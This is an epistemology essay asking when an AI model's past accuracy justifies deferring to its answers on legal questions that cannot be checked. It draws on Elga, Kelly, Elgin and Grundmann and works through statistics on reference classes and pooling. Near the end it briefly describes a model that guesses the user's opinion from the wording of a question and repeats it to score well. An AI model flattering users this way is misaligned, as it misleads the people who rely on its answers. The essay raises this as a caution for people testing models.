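# Can an AI Model's Track Record Justify Deferring to It When the Answer Cannot Be Checked?

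## What do peerhood, deference and missing ground truth mean?

Much of what people believe comes from sources they cannot check, and a common reason for trusting such a source is that it has been right before. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, examine this reason when they ask how far someone should move toward another person's contrary opinion, and whose opinions a person should simply adopt. Most of their work is about people, but it now also applies to AI models, because people ask them questions about law, medicine and history whose answers they have no way of checking. The evidence that a model deserves belief is often the share of past questions it answered correctly.

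Suppose a lawyer is reviewing a supply contract. One clause forbids her client to buy similar parts from anyone else for five years after the contract ends, and she has to advise whether the clause is enforceable. No court has ruled on a clause of this kind. She reads the nearest cases and concludes that it is unenforceable. Then she asks an AI model that has done well on legal questions before. It answers that the clause is enforceable and gives reasons that she finds respectable but not convincing. Given the model's record, should its answer change her view, and by how much?

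Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, splits a question like hers into how good the advisor's judgment is and how much the advisor's opinion should count, given a rating of that judgment. He answers the second question but doesn't say how to arrive at the rating, which he calls "a huge, difficult, and domain-specific matter". A track record is the obvious basis for one.

### Two meanings of "peer"

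Suppose the lawyer thinks the model is about as good as she is. Philosophers call such an equal an epistemic peer, though their definitions differ. Kelly's *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2006) defines two people as peers on a question if they are equally familiar with the relevant evidence and arguments and equal in general intellectual virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. Elgin's *Persistent disagreement* requires the same evidence, reasoning abilities, training and background assumptions, but then loosens this to "pretty much the same" because hardly any two real people would pass the strict test. Kelly also allows some slack, since whether two people count as equals, like whether they are the same height, depends on how finely one measures.

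Elga defines peerhood without the list of qualities. For him, you count a friend as your peer on a claim if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed about it. He admits that this usage is nonstandard, but argues that if you expect your friend to be the mistaken one whenever you disagree, it would be odd to call her your peer, however clever and well informed you think she is.

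Elga's definition is easier to apply to a model, because we can count how often a model is right without deciding whether it is thoughtful. The drawback is that the lawyer cannot tell just by looking whether a colleague or a model is as likely as she is to be right, though she can see that a colleague has read the same cases.

In the standard example in this literature, that knowledge comes from a track record. *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen 2007) describes five friends who agree to split a restaurant bill evenly with a 20% tip. One does the sum in his head and becomes confident that each share is $43, while another does the same and becomes equally confident that it is $45. Christensen thinks each should move towards the other until the two figures look about equally likely. That seems right, but he also stipulates that the two have a long history of dividing bills in their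 heads, that they nearly always agree, and that when they disagree, each has been right as often as the other. Without that history, they would have only the two figures, which don't show who made the mistake.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) gives a similar case with numbers. Janice and Danny took the same maths classes through school, and on the homework problems where their answers differed, Janice was right 40% of the time, Danny 40%, and neither 20%. So when they next disagree, Danny should think his answer is no more likely to be right than hers, and more likely to be wrong than right. (The lawyer has only two possible answers, enforceable or not, so if she disagreed with a peer she would end up 50% confident in her own.) Peers can be identified this way even without a separate tally of their disagreements. If two parties answered the same past questions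 and got equal totals, each must have been right on half of the questions that only one of them got right, because every other question adds the same amount to both totals.

The split can be even over many questions and still be uneven on a particular one. In another example from the encyclopedia, someone is sure that global warming is happening and thinks Taylor is as likely as he is to judge the matter correctly. But if Taylor denied it, he would put the chance that he was right at over 95%. Taylor is then his "likelihood peer" but not his "conditional peer", and Elga's definition is of a conditional peer. The lawyer would treat a model the same way if it told her that contracts do not need two parties, but she has no such certainty about her untested clause.

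### What a track record is

A track record is a source's past answers together with a score of how many were right. Grundmann's *Why Disagreement-Based Skepticism Cannot Escape the Challenge of Self-Defeat* describes how people argue from a track record. They count how often a method has given correct results in particular cases, generalise, and apply the resulting rate to the case at hand. The past cases used to calculate the rate are its reference class, and for the lawyer it matters a good deal whether that class is all legal questions or only untested clauses.

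Scoring a track record requires correct answers that come from somewhere other than the source being judged. In Elga's example, you and a friend judge a long series of horse races without being told who won, and you can only compare verdicts. Suppose you were entitled to be 70% confident that you were right each time you disagreed. After enough races, you could be almost certain that you had the better record and were the better judge, without learning a single result. Elga calls that absurd, and it is hard to disagree. A lawyer makes the same mistake if she marks the model wrong wherever it disagreed with her and then trusts it less because of its low marks.

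Grundmann says one does not always need a track record. If the friend at the restaurant is an ordinary adult, one may treat her as a peer at mental arithmetic without checking how often she got past bills right. In many everyday cases, training, reputation, intelligence, familiarity with the evidence and normality can substitute for a record. They fail where people who match on all of them still differ in how often they are right. In his chess example, two players can look alike on nearly every such indicator but have very different Elo ratings, which are based on game results.

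The shortcut looks weaker for a model than for the friend. It relies on long experience with people, which shows that most normal adults can add. A model's fluency and wide reading resemble intelligence and familiarity with the evidence, but the lawyer does not know whether they go together with being right about enforceability. She therefore needs a track record more than Christensen's diners do.

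### Strong peers and weak peers

Grundmann also distinguishes peers by their evidence. Strong peers have the same evidence and reason from it equally well, like the two diners looking at one bill. Weak peers reason equally well from different but equally good evidence. His example of weak peers is two equally renowned forecasters in a close presidential election, after the polls have shut. They have drawn different but equally representative samples of voters, and one forecasts a narrow win for candidate X while the other forecasts a narrow win for Y. Grundmann thinks both should suspend judgment, as the diners should.

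The reason is different, though. At the restaurant, the disagreement gives each diner reason to suspect a mistake in their own arithmetic. Grundmann calls this an undercutting defeater, where a defeater is information that removes or weakens a justification one had. The forecaster gets a rebutting defeater, which is new evidence for the opposite conclusion, here as strong as the evidence she started with. She need not suspect that she made a mistake.

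A model could at most be a weak peer. King (2012), in *Disagreement*, argues that even two human specialists seldom have the same evidence on a question of any complexity. He imagines two philosophers who read the same articles, attend the same conferences and keep matching logs of their hours, and he doubts that many real people who disagree go this far. If intuitions and experiences count as evidence, the requirement is even harder to meet, because people can report them but not share them directly.

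The lawyer and the model share less evidence than King's philosophers do. She can give the model the contract and the cases she has read, but not her fifteen years of watching local judges react to clauses that seemed unfair to them. The model's answer depends on a mass of training text that she has not read and could not list. Their evidence might still be equally good, which is all that weak peerhood requires. Having private evidence does not settle the dispute in her favour, since some of what the model's answer depends on is private too.

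### From peerhood to deference

Conciliationism is the view that people who find that a peer disagrees with them must become less confident in their belief. In its best-known form, Elga's equal weight view, they should think the peer as likely to be right as they are. The steadfast view is that they may keep their belief, and Kelly defends it for someone who has already gone through the evidence and arguments thoroughly. He thinks the disagreement alone does not make keeping the belief irrational, though it may be irrational if the peer has good reasons that the person has failed to appreciate.

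Neither view implies that the lawyer should adopt the model's answer because a peer gave it. If the model is her peer, conciliationism requires at most that she stop believing the clause is unenforceable. To adopt the model's answer, she would have to think it better placed than she is to judge the clause. Peerhood also doesn't establish how good either party's judgment is. Elgin gives the example of Bill and Beth, who know almost nothing about economics and disagree about whether Liberia's use of the US dollar weakens the currency. They are peers, but neither should hold an opinion on the question.

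A source is an epistemic authority for someone if it is substantially better placed than they are on a subject and they could learn by relying on it. A small advantage gives only a modest reason to defer. Say the lawyer is right on 80% of such questions, the model on 90%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the model is right with probability (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or about 69%. That gives her a reason to lean towards its answer, but she is still right in nearly a third of such disputes.

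Researchers disagree about whether an AI model can be an authority. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, holds that some AI systems qualify because of their demonstrated reliability and epistemic superiority. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, think a system can be a source of authority without being an expert. By contrast, *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that expertise requires some relation to understanding, so high predictive accuracy is not enough.

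Deference is adopting a source's answer, or moving towards it, because the source gave it. Elga's model of complete deference is his attitude to his local weather forecaster:

P(rain | the forecaster's probability for rain is x) = x

If she gives 60%, so does he. He defers to both her information and her judgment, but sometimes he should defer only to her judgment. Suppose he has been secretly seeding the clouds. Her 5% doesn't take this into account, so he should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding. The lawyer is in the same position if she has seen emails from the negotiations that the model doesn't have. She should then care about what the model would answer if it had them, which she can often find out by supplying them.

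Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable outside idealised cases. For example, people who normally trust a weather forecaster would stop believing her if she predicted a rain of eggplants. Most real deference is partial. Even when a source is an authority, philosophers disagree about whether its answer should replace one's own reasons (preemption) or be weighed with them (the total evidence view).

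### Four ways in which ground truth can be missing

Ground truth is the correct answer to a question, established independently of the source being judged. Sometimes it is easy to find. In Elgin's example, Fred spells a word "ignomineous" and George spells it "ignominious", and they can check a dictionary. The lawyer has nothing to look up. A person might be in her position for several different reasons, and a track record helps more with some of them than with others.

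The answer may not be known yet. Nobody can check today whether it will rain tomorrow, but yesterday's forecasts can be checked, and a track record helps most in cases like this. Christensen describes two meteorologists with the same data and equally good records who put the chance of rain at 55% and 45%. Their records are measured by Brier scores, which average the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), so a forecast of 55% followed by rain gets a penalty of 0.45², or about 0.20. It is still uncertain whether tomorrow is like the days on which they earned their scores.

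In other cases the answer exists but takes too much work to obtain. Suppose a law firm must find the relevant documents among two million. A lawyer could check any one of them but not all. If a model does the sorting, she can read a few hundred documents picked at random and score the model on those. This record can be nearly as useful as the forecasters', but it is less useful if she checks only the short and easy documents. In the extreme case, the answer can't be obtained at all. *Epistemic Peerhood and the Epistemology of Disagreement* (Simpson 2013) describes two friends, one who remembers eating sandwiches at lunch last week and one who remembers sushi, who may have no way to find out which it was. A track record for their memories would then have to come from other lunches that can be checked, for example against receipts.

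For other questions, the best anyone can get is expert opinion. Elgin's palaeontologists Jack and Jill disagree about whether the Neanderthals died out or have living descendants, on evidence that she describes as equivocal. The question still has a correct answer. Kelly insists that the same is true of whether Truman wanted to intimidate the Soviet Union when he decided to drop the atomic bomb, however much qualified historians differ. But someone scoring a model on such questions can only compare its answers with the experts' verdicts. These verdicts are proxy labels, stand-ins for the correct answer, so the score measures agreement with the experts, and a model loses marks for correcting their mistakes but not for repeating them. A good record may therefore support using the model where one would otherwise have asked an expert, but by itself it cannot show that the model is better than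 the experts.

The hardest case is a question with no agreed way to check the answer. In Elga's example, Ann and Beth disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have also discussed whether people have souls, whether doctors may ever leave a dying baby untreated, and how large a part rights should play in ethics. Ann thinks Beth got most of these wrong, so she does not count Beth as a peer on abortion, and Beth could grade Ann the same way. They have many past answers to compare, but no way of scoring them that both would accept. Grundmann similarly argues that one can score philosophers' past answers only by relying on many philosophical beliefs of one's own. A track record therefore helps least on such questions, at least between people who do not already share most of the surrounding views.

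The kind of ground truth the lawyer is missing depends on what she is asking about the clause. If she wants to know how the court of appeal will rule in a case due next year, the answer is not yet known, and she can score the model on rulings that came out after it had answered. If no one will ever pay to litigate the clause, a ruling is too costly to obtain, and she must look to similar clauses that did reach a court. She might instead be asking what the law, correctly read, requires. Courts can get that wrong, so even a ruling would be an expert opinion, though a binding one. And if the legal test is whether the clause is "unreasonable", and judges disagree about what fairness demands between a large supplier and a small buyer, there may be no agreed way to check part of her question.

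## When does a past record bear on a new question?

Suppose the lawyer has a file of 500 yes-or-no legal questions that she asked the model over two years and whose correct answers she has since learned. The model got 460 right, or 92%. Most of the questions had little to do with untested clauses. For example, she asked whether a client had missed a filing deadline or whether a landlord had given enough notice. How much should this record count when she asks about her clause?

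If the lawyer relies on a count of the model's right answers, she doesn't have to compare its evidence and training with her own. *Disagreement and Change of View* (Lougheed, 2019) discusses Christensen's idea of accuracy-peers, who have equally good records of holding true beliefs. If an accuracy-peer disagrees with you, you have a reason to doubt your answer even if both of you reasoned well. But the lawyer now has to compare the new question with the ones in the model's record.

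Philosophers usually spend only a word or two on how similar the past questions must be to the new one. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly imagines two people whose past records suggest that they are about equally reliable in "the domain in question". Syndicate's online *Symposium Introduction* describes peers as having roughly the same track record "on the issue". These could be very different records. A lawyer with a record of 500 questions in law may have answered only a handful about whether a particular kind of clause is enforceable.

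### A requirement of similarity

Intuitively, a record supports relying on a source only if the past questions are relevantly similar to the new one. One can reconstruct this requirement from Elgin's work, but *Persistent disagreement* does not state it. Her definition of peers leaves out how often they have been right.

Elgin thinks peers can plausibly keep their beliefs only if they are "cognitively competent with regard to the topic under dispute". Bill and Beth, who disagreed about Liberia and the dollar, do not meet this condition. If the competence must concern the topic, the evidence for it must too. For example, a spelling test would not show that Jack and Jill are competent palaeontologists.

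The threshold also means that matching another source's record isn't enough. Two sources that have each been right on half of a long series of yes-or-no questions have equal records, but neither has done better than a coin toss.

*Elgin's Community-Oriented Steadfastness* defends Elgin's view that researchers may sometimes hold their ground for the good of inquiry. It considers a condition for doing so that is worded similarly to the requirement, namely that a researcher reasonably takes her situation to be "relevantly and sufficiently similar to past cases" where someone's persistence helped their community. Its example is Ignaz Semmelweis, the nineteenth-century physician who made his students wash their hands before delivering babies, against the medical opinion of his day. But the condition is the paper's own proposal, and it concerns whether persistence helps the community, not whether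 a source is accurate.

The paper also suggests that Elgin could reject the condition as too demanding. People may disagree about which past cases are similar enough, so a researcher would need grounds for standing by her judgment of similarity, and then grounds for standing by those grounds. The lawyer could face the same problem if she thinks restrictions on former employees closely match her clause, but a colleague thinks courts treat them quite differently. However, she can make some progress by looking at results.

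### What makes a past question similar?

A shared feature matters if it makes a difference to how often the model is right:

P(right | the question has the feature) ≠ P(right | the question lacks it)

The typeface of the contract presumably fails this test, but the subject matter often passes, and most people would look at it first. In *Track Records*, Huang gives the example of a financial analyst whose success in predicting the energy market might be some evidence about her predictions for renewable energy. Success in making electric cars might likewise be evidence about someone's prospects with electric helicopters. Huang does not try to say in general which past successes count, and says that a broader notion of a track record brings its own problems.

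Questions on the same subject can require different methods and evidence. If a statute gives buyers 30 days to reject faulty goods, a model can recall the rule to answer whether a buyer may reject them on day 35. No such rule exists for the lawyer's clause, so the model has to argue from cases that resemble it only in part. It might be excellent at recalling rules and poor at arguing from analogies. If so, its record on negligence questions with conflicting precedents could be a better guide to its answer about her clause than its record on most contract questions. It also matters whether the answer depends on published cases or on documents that only the lawyer has seen.

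Difficulty can make a total misleading even if every answer in it is correctly scored. Huang notes that a top scientist who works only on extremely hard questions may have a worse record than less able colleagues. Suppose 400 of the lawyer's 500 questions were easy and 100 were hard, and compare the model with a specialist whom people mostly consult on hard ones:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Total |
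|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 392 of 400 (98%) | 68 of 100 (68%) | 460 of 500 (92%) |
| Specialist | 99 of 100 (99%) | 320 of 400 (80%) | 419 of 500 (84%) |

The specialist is better on both kinds of question but has the lower total. If the question about the clause is hard, the lawyer should compare the scores on hard questions, 68% and 80%.

How the questions got into the record also matters. Huang points out that experts may prefer to share their controversial beliefs, because the public is less interested in settled ones, so a layperson who judges experts by what they share will get a skewed picture. The lawyer's file is similarly skewed if she wrote down the model's memorable blunders but not its routine successes.

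She and the model disagree about her new question, which makes it unusual. Suppose she also got 460 of the 500 right, and the two of them gave different answers to 60 questions. Since their totals are equal, each was right on 30 of those. The model was right on 92% of all the questions but only 50% of those where they disagreed. Unless she knows something else about the clause that sets it apart from those 60, she should use the 50%.

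### Is it still the same model?

The past answers must also come from a source similar to the one the lawyer is asking now. People usually take this for granted with a human colleague, whose abilities change slowly, but a developer can replace a model overnight and keep its name. The lawyer's record belongs to one version of the model, with particular standing instructions (its prompt) and tools, such as a search engine for case law. If she built the record with the search engine on and now asks the model without it, she is relying on a setup she has not tested.

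An update can raise the model's total score and still make it worse at the kind of question she needs answered. Suppose 20 of the 500 questions were about unusual restrictions on what a party may do after a contract ends, and the old version got 12 of these right. The new version corrects 14 of the old version's mistakes on the other 480 questions but gets 4 more of the 20 wrong. A developer who reported only the total could truthfully call this an improvement, since the total rises from 460 to 470, even though the score on the questions most like hers falls from 12 to 8.

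She could put the old questions to the new version, starting with those 20. This is quick, but the new version's training text may include rulings issued after the old version answered, so it might repeat answers that the old version had to work out. Fresh questions avoid this problem, but it takes time for enough of them to be decided. Until then, the old record is weaker evidence about the new version than it was about the old one. How much weaker depends on how much updates usually change the model's answers to questions of this kind, which she may not know.

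### The reference class problem

Suppose the model has not been updated. It has answered 460 of 500 legal questions correctly, but only 12 of the 20 most like the new one. Should the lawyer put the probability that it is right about her clause at around 92% or around 60%?

This is an instance of the reference class problem. Every question belongs to many classes, and the success rate can be different in each. Hers is a legal question, a contract question and a question about restrictions after a contract ends. She can't solve this by choosing past questions that match hers in every respect, because there aren't any.

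Take the two classes separately. Before looking at the scores, suppose she treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If the model was then right on s out of n questions, the probability that it will be right on the next one is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

For all 500 questions, this gives 461/502, or about 92%, with a 95% probability that the model's underlying success rate is between about 89% and 94%. For the 20 similar questions, it gives 13/22, or about 59%, with a 95% interval from a little under 40% to a little under 80%.

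The broad class gives a much more precise figure, but it is a precise estimate of the model's success on the mixture of questions that she happened to ask. More deadlines and landlords would make it narrower still without telling her any more about unusual clauses. Chance is also a poor explanation of the lower score. If the model's underlying rate on the 20 questions were 92%, it would get 12 or fewer right less than once in 10,000 times. (This assumes that she picked the 20 for their similarity to her clause before looking at the scores. If she noticed some mistakes first and then looked for a description that fitted them, the calculation is worthless.)

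Always using the narrowest class that has any cases in it doesn't work either, because her clause fits more than one narrow class, and these can give estimates on opposite sides of 50%. Suppose 8 of the 20 questions were about supply contracts, like hers, and the model got 7 of them right. The same formula then gives 80%. Suppose also that 10 of the 20 were about restrictions lasting more than three years, like hers, and the model got 4 of those right. That gives 42%. With so few cases, either figure could easily be due to chance.

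Even with all 20 questions, she can't be sure the model is competent on this topic, because someone who tossed a coin for each answer would get at least 12 right about a quarter of the time. She should compare the model's 60% on these hard questions with her own score on them, not with her 92% on everything, since questions that are hard for the model may also be hard for her. If she got 14 of the 20 right, she did slightly better than the model on them, even though their overall scores are equal.

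### Combining the two classes

The lawyer doesn't have to choose one class and ignore the other. Statisticians use a method called partial pooling, which starts from the broad success rate and moves towards the narrow one as the narrow class accumulates cases. A simple version is

estimate = (k × m + s) / (k + n)

Here s and n are the score and size of the narrow class, so 12 and 20. The broad rate, m, is the model's success rate on the other 480 questions, which is 448/480, or about 93%. The number k is how many questions' worth of evidence the broad rate should count for. It should be large if the model does about equally well on every topic and small if its success varies a lot from topic to topic. In a standard version of the method, the results are:

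| How much success rates vary between topics (standard deviation) | k | Estimate for the new question |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 percentage points | 5 | 67% |
| About 5 percentage points | 20 | 77% |
| About 2.5 percentage points | 100 | 88% |

The estimate approaches the broad rate of 93% as k grows, and the raw 60% from the 20 questions as k shrinks towards zero. The earlier figure of 59% comes from the same formula with m = 50% and k = 2. A lawyer who uses the narrow class alone with a uniform prior therefore assumes that the other 480 questions have no bearing on her clause. That assumption seems too strong, since answering those questions must have taken some of the same skills.

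To estimate k, she could sort the other 480 questions into 24 topics of 20 questions each and see how much the model's scores differ. Even if the model were equally good at every topic, luck alone would give scores on such small groups a standard deviation of between 5 and 6 percentage points, so only variation beyond this shows a real difference between topics. The 20 questions are also evidence about k. A score of 12 out of 20 would be extremely unlikely if topics differed by only 2.5 percentage points, so the 88% in the table is hard to defend.

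Apart from the scores, she has a reason to expect this topic to be harder than the others, because no court has ruled on a clause like hers. Pooling with the whole file also assumes she has no such reason, so it would make more sense to pool the 20 questions with other hard questions. If the 20 are among the 100 hard questions from before, the model got 56 of the remaining 80 right, or 70%. With k = 20, the estimate falls from 77% to 65%.

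That is a large change from one decision about which questions belong together, so partial pooling does not make the reference class problem go away. Someone still has to decide which features to sort the questions by. But it can show whether a proposed feature has made a difference in the past, and it keeps a handful of cases from counting for more than they should. (Researchers can also reweight a benchmark so that its mix of questions matches real use, which again requires a choice of features to match.)

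### Good records that come from luck

A record can mislead even when all the past questions concern the same thing as the new one. Huang shows this with a computer simulation of scientists who use track records to choose whom to believe. The scientists estimate how likely a coin is to land heads, which stands in for any proportion real scientists might estimate, such as how often a treatment works. There are six possible answers, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and revises their probabilities for the six answers. They make random errors in these revisions, and some scientists are better than others because their errors are smaller.

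The agents also predict each toss. An agent's track record is the average accuracy of its predictions so far, and all agents can see all records. Huang intends this to be as favourable to track records as possible: nobody hides a failure, nobody has harder questions than anyone else, and each agent keeps the same tendency to make errors throughout. (A model that its developer keeps updating does not meet the last condition.)

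In the baseline version, agents rely only on their own tosses. In the testimony version, they also listen to the agents with the best records:

new opinion = c × opinion from own evidence + (1 − c) × average opinion of chosen agents

Each agent has its own weight c, between 0 and 1. Some agents listen only to the top 5%, while others listen to the whole top half.

Average accuracy was lower than in the baseline, even though one would expect the weaker agents to gain from listening to the stronger ones. Huang also measured how closely an agent's accuracy matched its standing, meaning how much the others sought its opinion. Averaged over 600 runs of 100 rounds each, the match was much weaker when agents used testimony.

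Huang's explanation is that some agents do well in the early rounds by luck, and others then adopt their opinions, mistakes included. By the time the records contain enough predictions to identify good judges, the agents' opinions have become so similar that the records hardly distinguish them. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, for example, an agent who puts the chance at 70% will predict only slightly better than one who puts it at 72%. On the squared-error measure that Huang uses, the expected gap between them would take more than 8,000 tosses to reach two standard errors.

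Two changes to the simulation support this explanation. Accuracy improved greatly when agents waited until round 51 before listening to anyone. It improved only modestly when half of them chose whom to listen to at random, because they sometimes listened to poor judges. Choosing by record therefore does harm when agents start too early and a few of them have most of the influence. That influence would be harmless if the most influential agents were consistently the most accurate.

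It is unclear how often real communities meet these conditions. Huang suggests, while calling the parallel imperfect, that something similar may have happened in psychology, where striking early findings about priming (the effect of subtle cues on behaviour) shaped later research and then failed to replicate. In an earlier simulation by Bruner and Holman, however, unreliable agents did learn to consult reliable ones. Those agents learned slowly, saw only the results of those they had consulted, and could change how many others they listened to. In Huang's simulation, each agent's selectivity is fixed. Huang suggests that real science is probably somewhere in between.

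Consulting the model does not change its opinions, so the lawyer's situation lacks most of the feedback in the simulation. But early luck could still mislead her when she decides which model to use. Suppose she tries ten models, each with a true success rate of 60%, on 20 yes-or-no questions about unusual clauses. If their errors are independent, there is about a 74% chance that at least one model will get 15 or more right. She would probably choose that model and assume its success rate is at least 75%, but she should expect it to get only about 12 right on another 20 questions of the same kind.

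## How can a record be scored without already knowing the answers?

The lawyer had since learned the correct answers to the 500 questions in her file, but she could have learned them in very different ways. She only had to read the court's rules and look at a calendar to see whether a client had missed a filing deadline. A judge may have decided whether a landlord gave enough notice. She may have asked a senior partner about an unusual restriction in a contract, or worked out an answer herself and graded the model against it.

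In each case she needed a justified belief about which answer was right, which is a belief about the law, the very subject she is testing the model on. People who can already judge a subject can easily score a record, but they need help less than those who can't, who seem unable to score it.

### Grundmann's circularity argument

Grundmann turns this problem into an argument about philosophy. His opponent is a sceptic who says that philosophers disagree with their peers about nearly everything, and that most philosophical beliefs are therefore unjustified. (The sceptic exempts a few basic principles about how to form beliefs. Otherwise the argument would undermine its own premise that one should give way to peers.) Grundmann's reply has four steps:

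1. The sceptic's argument works only if philosophers are justified in believing that their opponents are at least weak peers, with equally good evidence and equally good reasoning.
2. In philosophy, they can be justified in believing this only by relying on track records.
3. They can score those track records only if many of their own philosophical beliefs are justified.
4. If many of their philosophical beliefs are justified, the sceptic is wrong.

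So the sceptic's argument succeeds only if its conclusion is false. Grundmann thinks steps 3 and 4 are true more or less by definition, and he defends the other two at length.

A sceptic might object to step 1 that it doesn't matter who the opponents are. If philosophers split evenly on every question, at most half of their answers are right, so their methods must be unreliable. Grundmann replies that this would follow only if they all used the same method. A basketball team can score on half its shots even though one of its players hardly ever misses. He also rejects the principle that people must suspend judgment unless they have reason to think themselves better than whoever disagrees. If a stranger stood up after a public lecture, said that its main claim was false, and left, the speaker would have no idea how competent the stranger was, but it would be absurd for her to give up the claim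 for that reason alone. A model about which the lawyer knew nothing would be in much the same position as the stranger.

Step 2 is more surprising, because people usually recognise their peers without looking at records. Grundmann collects the indicators that philosophers have suggested:

- general intelligence, rationality and thoughtfulness
- familiarity with the evidence and arguments
- freedom from bias
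- training and reputation
- skill in debate
- creativity and the ability to build theories
- being a cognitively normal person

He accepts that two people who match on most of these indicators are often about equally reliable. His example of Yoko and Zoe is meant to show that this fails in philosophy. They are young professors who match on every indicator, but Yoko says other possible worlds are as real as ours and Zoe says they are not. Both have read all the literature, published three papers in leading journals and argued the question with each other for years, and an observer could not say who argues better.

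If Yoko or Zoe had made a simple mistake, they would have found it by now. Grundmann thinks the best explanation of their dispute is that they judge theories differently. Yoko cares most about how much a theory explains, while Zoe cares most about how little it assumes to exist. He thinks two methods that lead to such different conclusions are unlikely to be equally reliable. If so, matching on the indicators is poor evidence that Yoko and Zoe are equally likely to be right. He can't fix the list of indicators by adding "judges theories in the same way", because two people who matched on that too would no longer disagree.

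The argument is weakest where it infers unequal reliability from different methods. Grundmann admits that the two methods could be equally reliable, and he doesn't estimate how much they are likely to differ. If Yoko's method is right 52% of the time and Zoe's 50%, they are peers for any practical purpose.

He compares philosophy with chess, where ratings come from the results of games. When similar players have very different ratings, that is direct evidence that the indicators fail. Philosophy has no such results, so he has only the indirect evidence that the disagreements persist. He thinks the sciences are different again, because a scientist's reputation properly reflects how reliable their forecasts are.

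A philosopher's track record would have to consist of entries like "I believed p, my opponent believed not-p, and later it turned out that p". But no later event settles whether, for example, other possible worlds are real. That question can "turn out" one way or the other only in the sense that someone forms another philosophical belief about it.

The sceptic could assume, for the sake of argument, that I am a reliable philosopher. I can then use my beliefs to score the records, but I find that my opponents are my peers and have to give up my beliefs. Grundmann replies that this is only one of the optimistic assumptions I could make. Perhaps only some of my philosophical beliefs are reliable, and those might show that I was right in most of the disputes. This reply seems correct, but it also shows how much the score depends on which beliefs I start from.

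### Does the same circle appear in medicine and law?

In medicine, step 2 is doubtful because people can compare training and reputation with how patients fare. If surgeons with a certain training lose fewer patients, a new patient can rely on the training without a record for the individual surgeon.

Step 3 is still true in medicine, but it causes little difficulty there. Scoring a diagnosis of appendicitis requires a justified medical belief about whether the patient had appendicitis. But a pathologist forms that belief by examining the removed appendix, while the doctor made the diagnosis by pressing on the patient's abdomen. Someone who distrusted every bedside diagnosis could still use the pathologist's reports to score them. The circle is a problem only when the scorer can't reach the answer without using the kind of judgment that is in doubt.

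Kelly remarks that uncontroversial track records are much easier to get for weather forecasts than for answers in metaphysics. Law has questions of both kinds. A ruling can settle how a court would decide, but to judge what the law really requires of an untested clause, the lawyer has to argue from similar cases just as the model did, and she is not much better off than Yoko and Zoe. Her file probably contains some questions of each kind.

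In 2001, the philosopher Alvin Goldman addressed a version of this problem when he asked how a novice could choose between experts. Suppose an astronomer predicts that a solar eclipse will be visible from a certain town on a certain day. A novice can't follow her calculations but can stand in the town that day and look up. So the novice can score the astronomer without knowing any astronomy beyond what an eclipse looks like.

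People without expertise can score many answers by checking them against what happens later. If a mechanic says a new pump will stop a leak, the car's owner can see whether it does. A lawyer's client with no legal training could ask a model to predict the rulings in 50 pending cases, then score it once the courts have decided.

Checking predictions against outcomes works less well when the outcome is ambiguous. A patient who recovers after a treatment might have recovered anyway, so a novice would have to compare many treated and untreated patients, which takes some expertise. A novice may also misjudge how hard a prediction was. Anyone can copy the dates of eclipses from a published table, and a model can consistently answer questions about legal deadlines correctly without being good at anything a lawyer finds difficult.

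Many expert claims never lead to anything a novice could observe. If nobody litigates the clause, there will be no ruling to read. The model's success on other clauses may still be evidence about this one, but that requires a further inference from checkable questions to uncheckable ones.

### Scoring a source by its agreement with oneself

When no later event settles the answer, people tend to rely on their own opinion, which Elga thinks can be reasonable on controversial subjects. He contrasts Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion, with two friends who disagree about 5,243,324 × 922. Each friend can set aside their own calculation and still judge the other by training and past results in arithmetic. But if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she still thinks Beth got most of the related questions wrong. Elga concludes that people who disagree on many related questions will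 generally not consider each other peers.

One objection is that Ann has no right to assume she is correct about the related questions, and should instead treat the whole cluster as one large dispute and set all of it aside. Elga replies that she would then have no definite opinion of Beth. You can say what you think of Jennifer Lopez apart from what the tabloids say, but not apart from your belief that the Earth exists, because too much else depends on that belief. Ann's views on the cluster are similarly tied to most of what she thinks about ethics and politics, including who is good at ethics.

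Another objection is that this amounts to listening only to people who already agree with you. Elga answers that everyone should still hear opposing arguments with an open mind. He also points out that most people disagree with their political or philosophical group about something, so they will often have to give considerable weight to a friend's dissenting view. But he accepts that in practice people will defer most to those whose views are close to their own.

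Elgin doubts that disagreeing on many related questions stops people from being peers. In her example, palaeontologists who disagree about what happened to the Neanderthals probably also disagree about the Neanderthals' tools, communities, mental abilities and resistance to disease. The evidence on all these questions is thin, and a researcher's view on one tends to go with their views on the others. She thinks such broad disagreement is normal among equally competent researchers.

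Part of this dispute is about the word "peer". Elgin's peers have much the same evidence and abilities, while Elga's are equally likely to be right, so Jack could accept that Jill is as well trained as he is and still expect her to be wrong. But Elgin's example also suggests that Ann could overcount her disagreements with Beth. If five of Beth's answers follow from one assumption that Ann rejects, Ann should count them as one disagreement. And even if Elga is right about what Ann should think of Beth, given everything else Ann believes, Ann could never learn from this kind of score that she is the one who keeps getting things wrong.

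Some numbers show how badly it can mislead. Suppose the lawyer is right on 80% of hard yes-or-no questions, and she scores two models by how often they agree with her. The better model is right on 95%, and its errors are independent of hers. It agrees with her when both are right or both are wrong:

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.77

The worse model thinks exactly as she does, mistakes included. It is right on only 80% of the questions but gets a score of 100%, so she would choose it by a wide margin. A model that was always right would score 80%. If she were right only half the time, every model whose errors were independent of hers would score 50%, however good or bad it was. (A model that guessed her opinion from the way she worded the question, and repeated it, would also do very well. This is a good reason to ask without giving away what she thinks.)

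If she knew that she was right 80% of the time, and that the errors were independent, she could work backwards from the 77%:

(0.77 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.95

But she would need a scored record of her own answers to know her success rate on such questions. Statisticians can estimate everyone's accuracy without an answer key, using the pattern of agreement among their answers, but these methods rely on similar assumptions about errors.

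### When experts write the answer key

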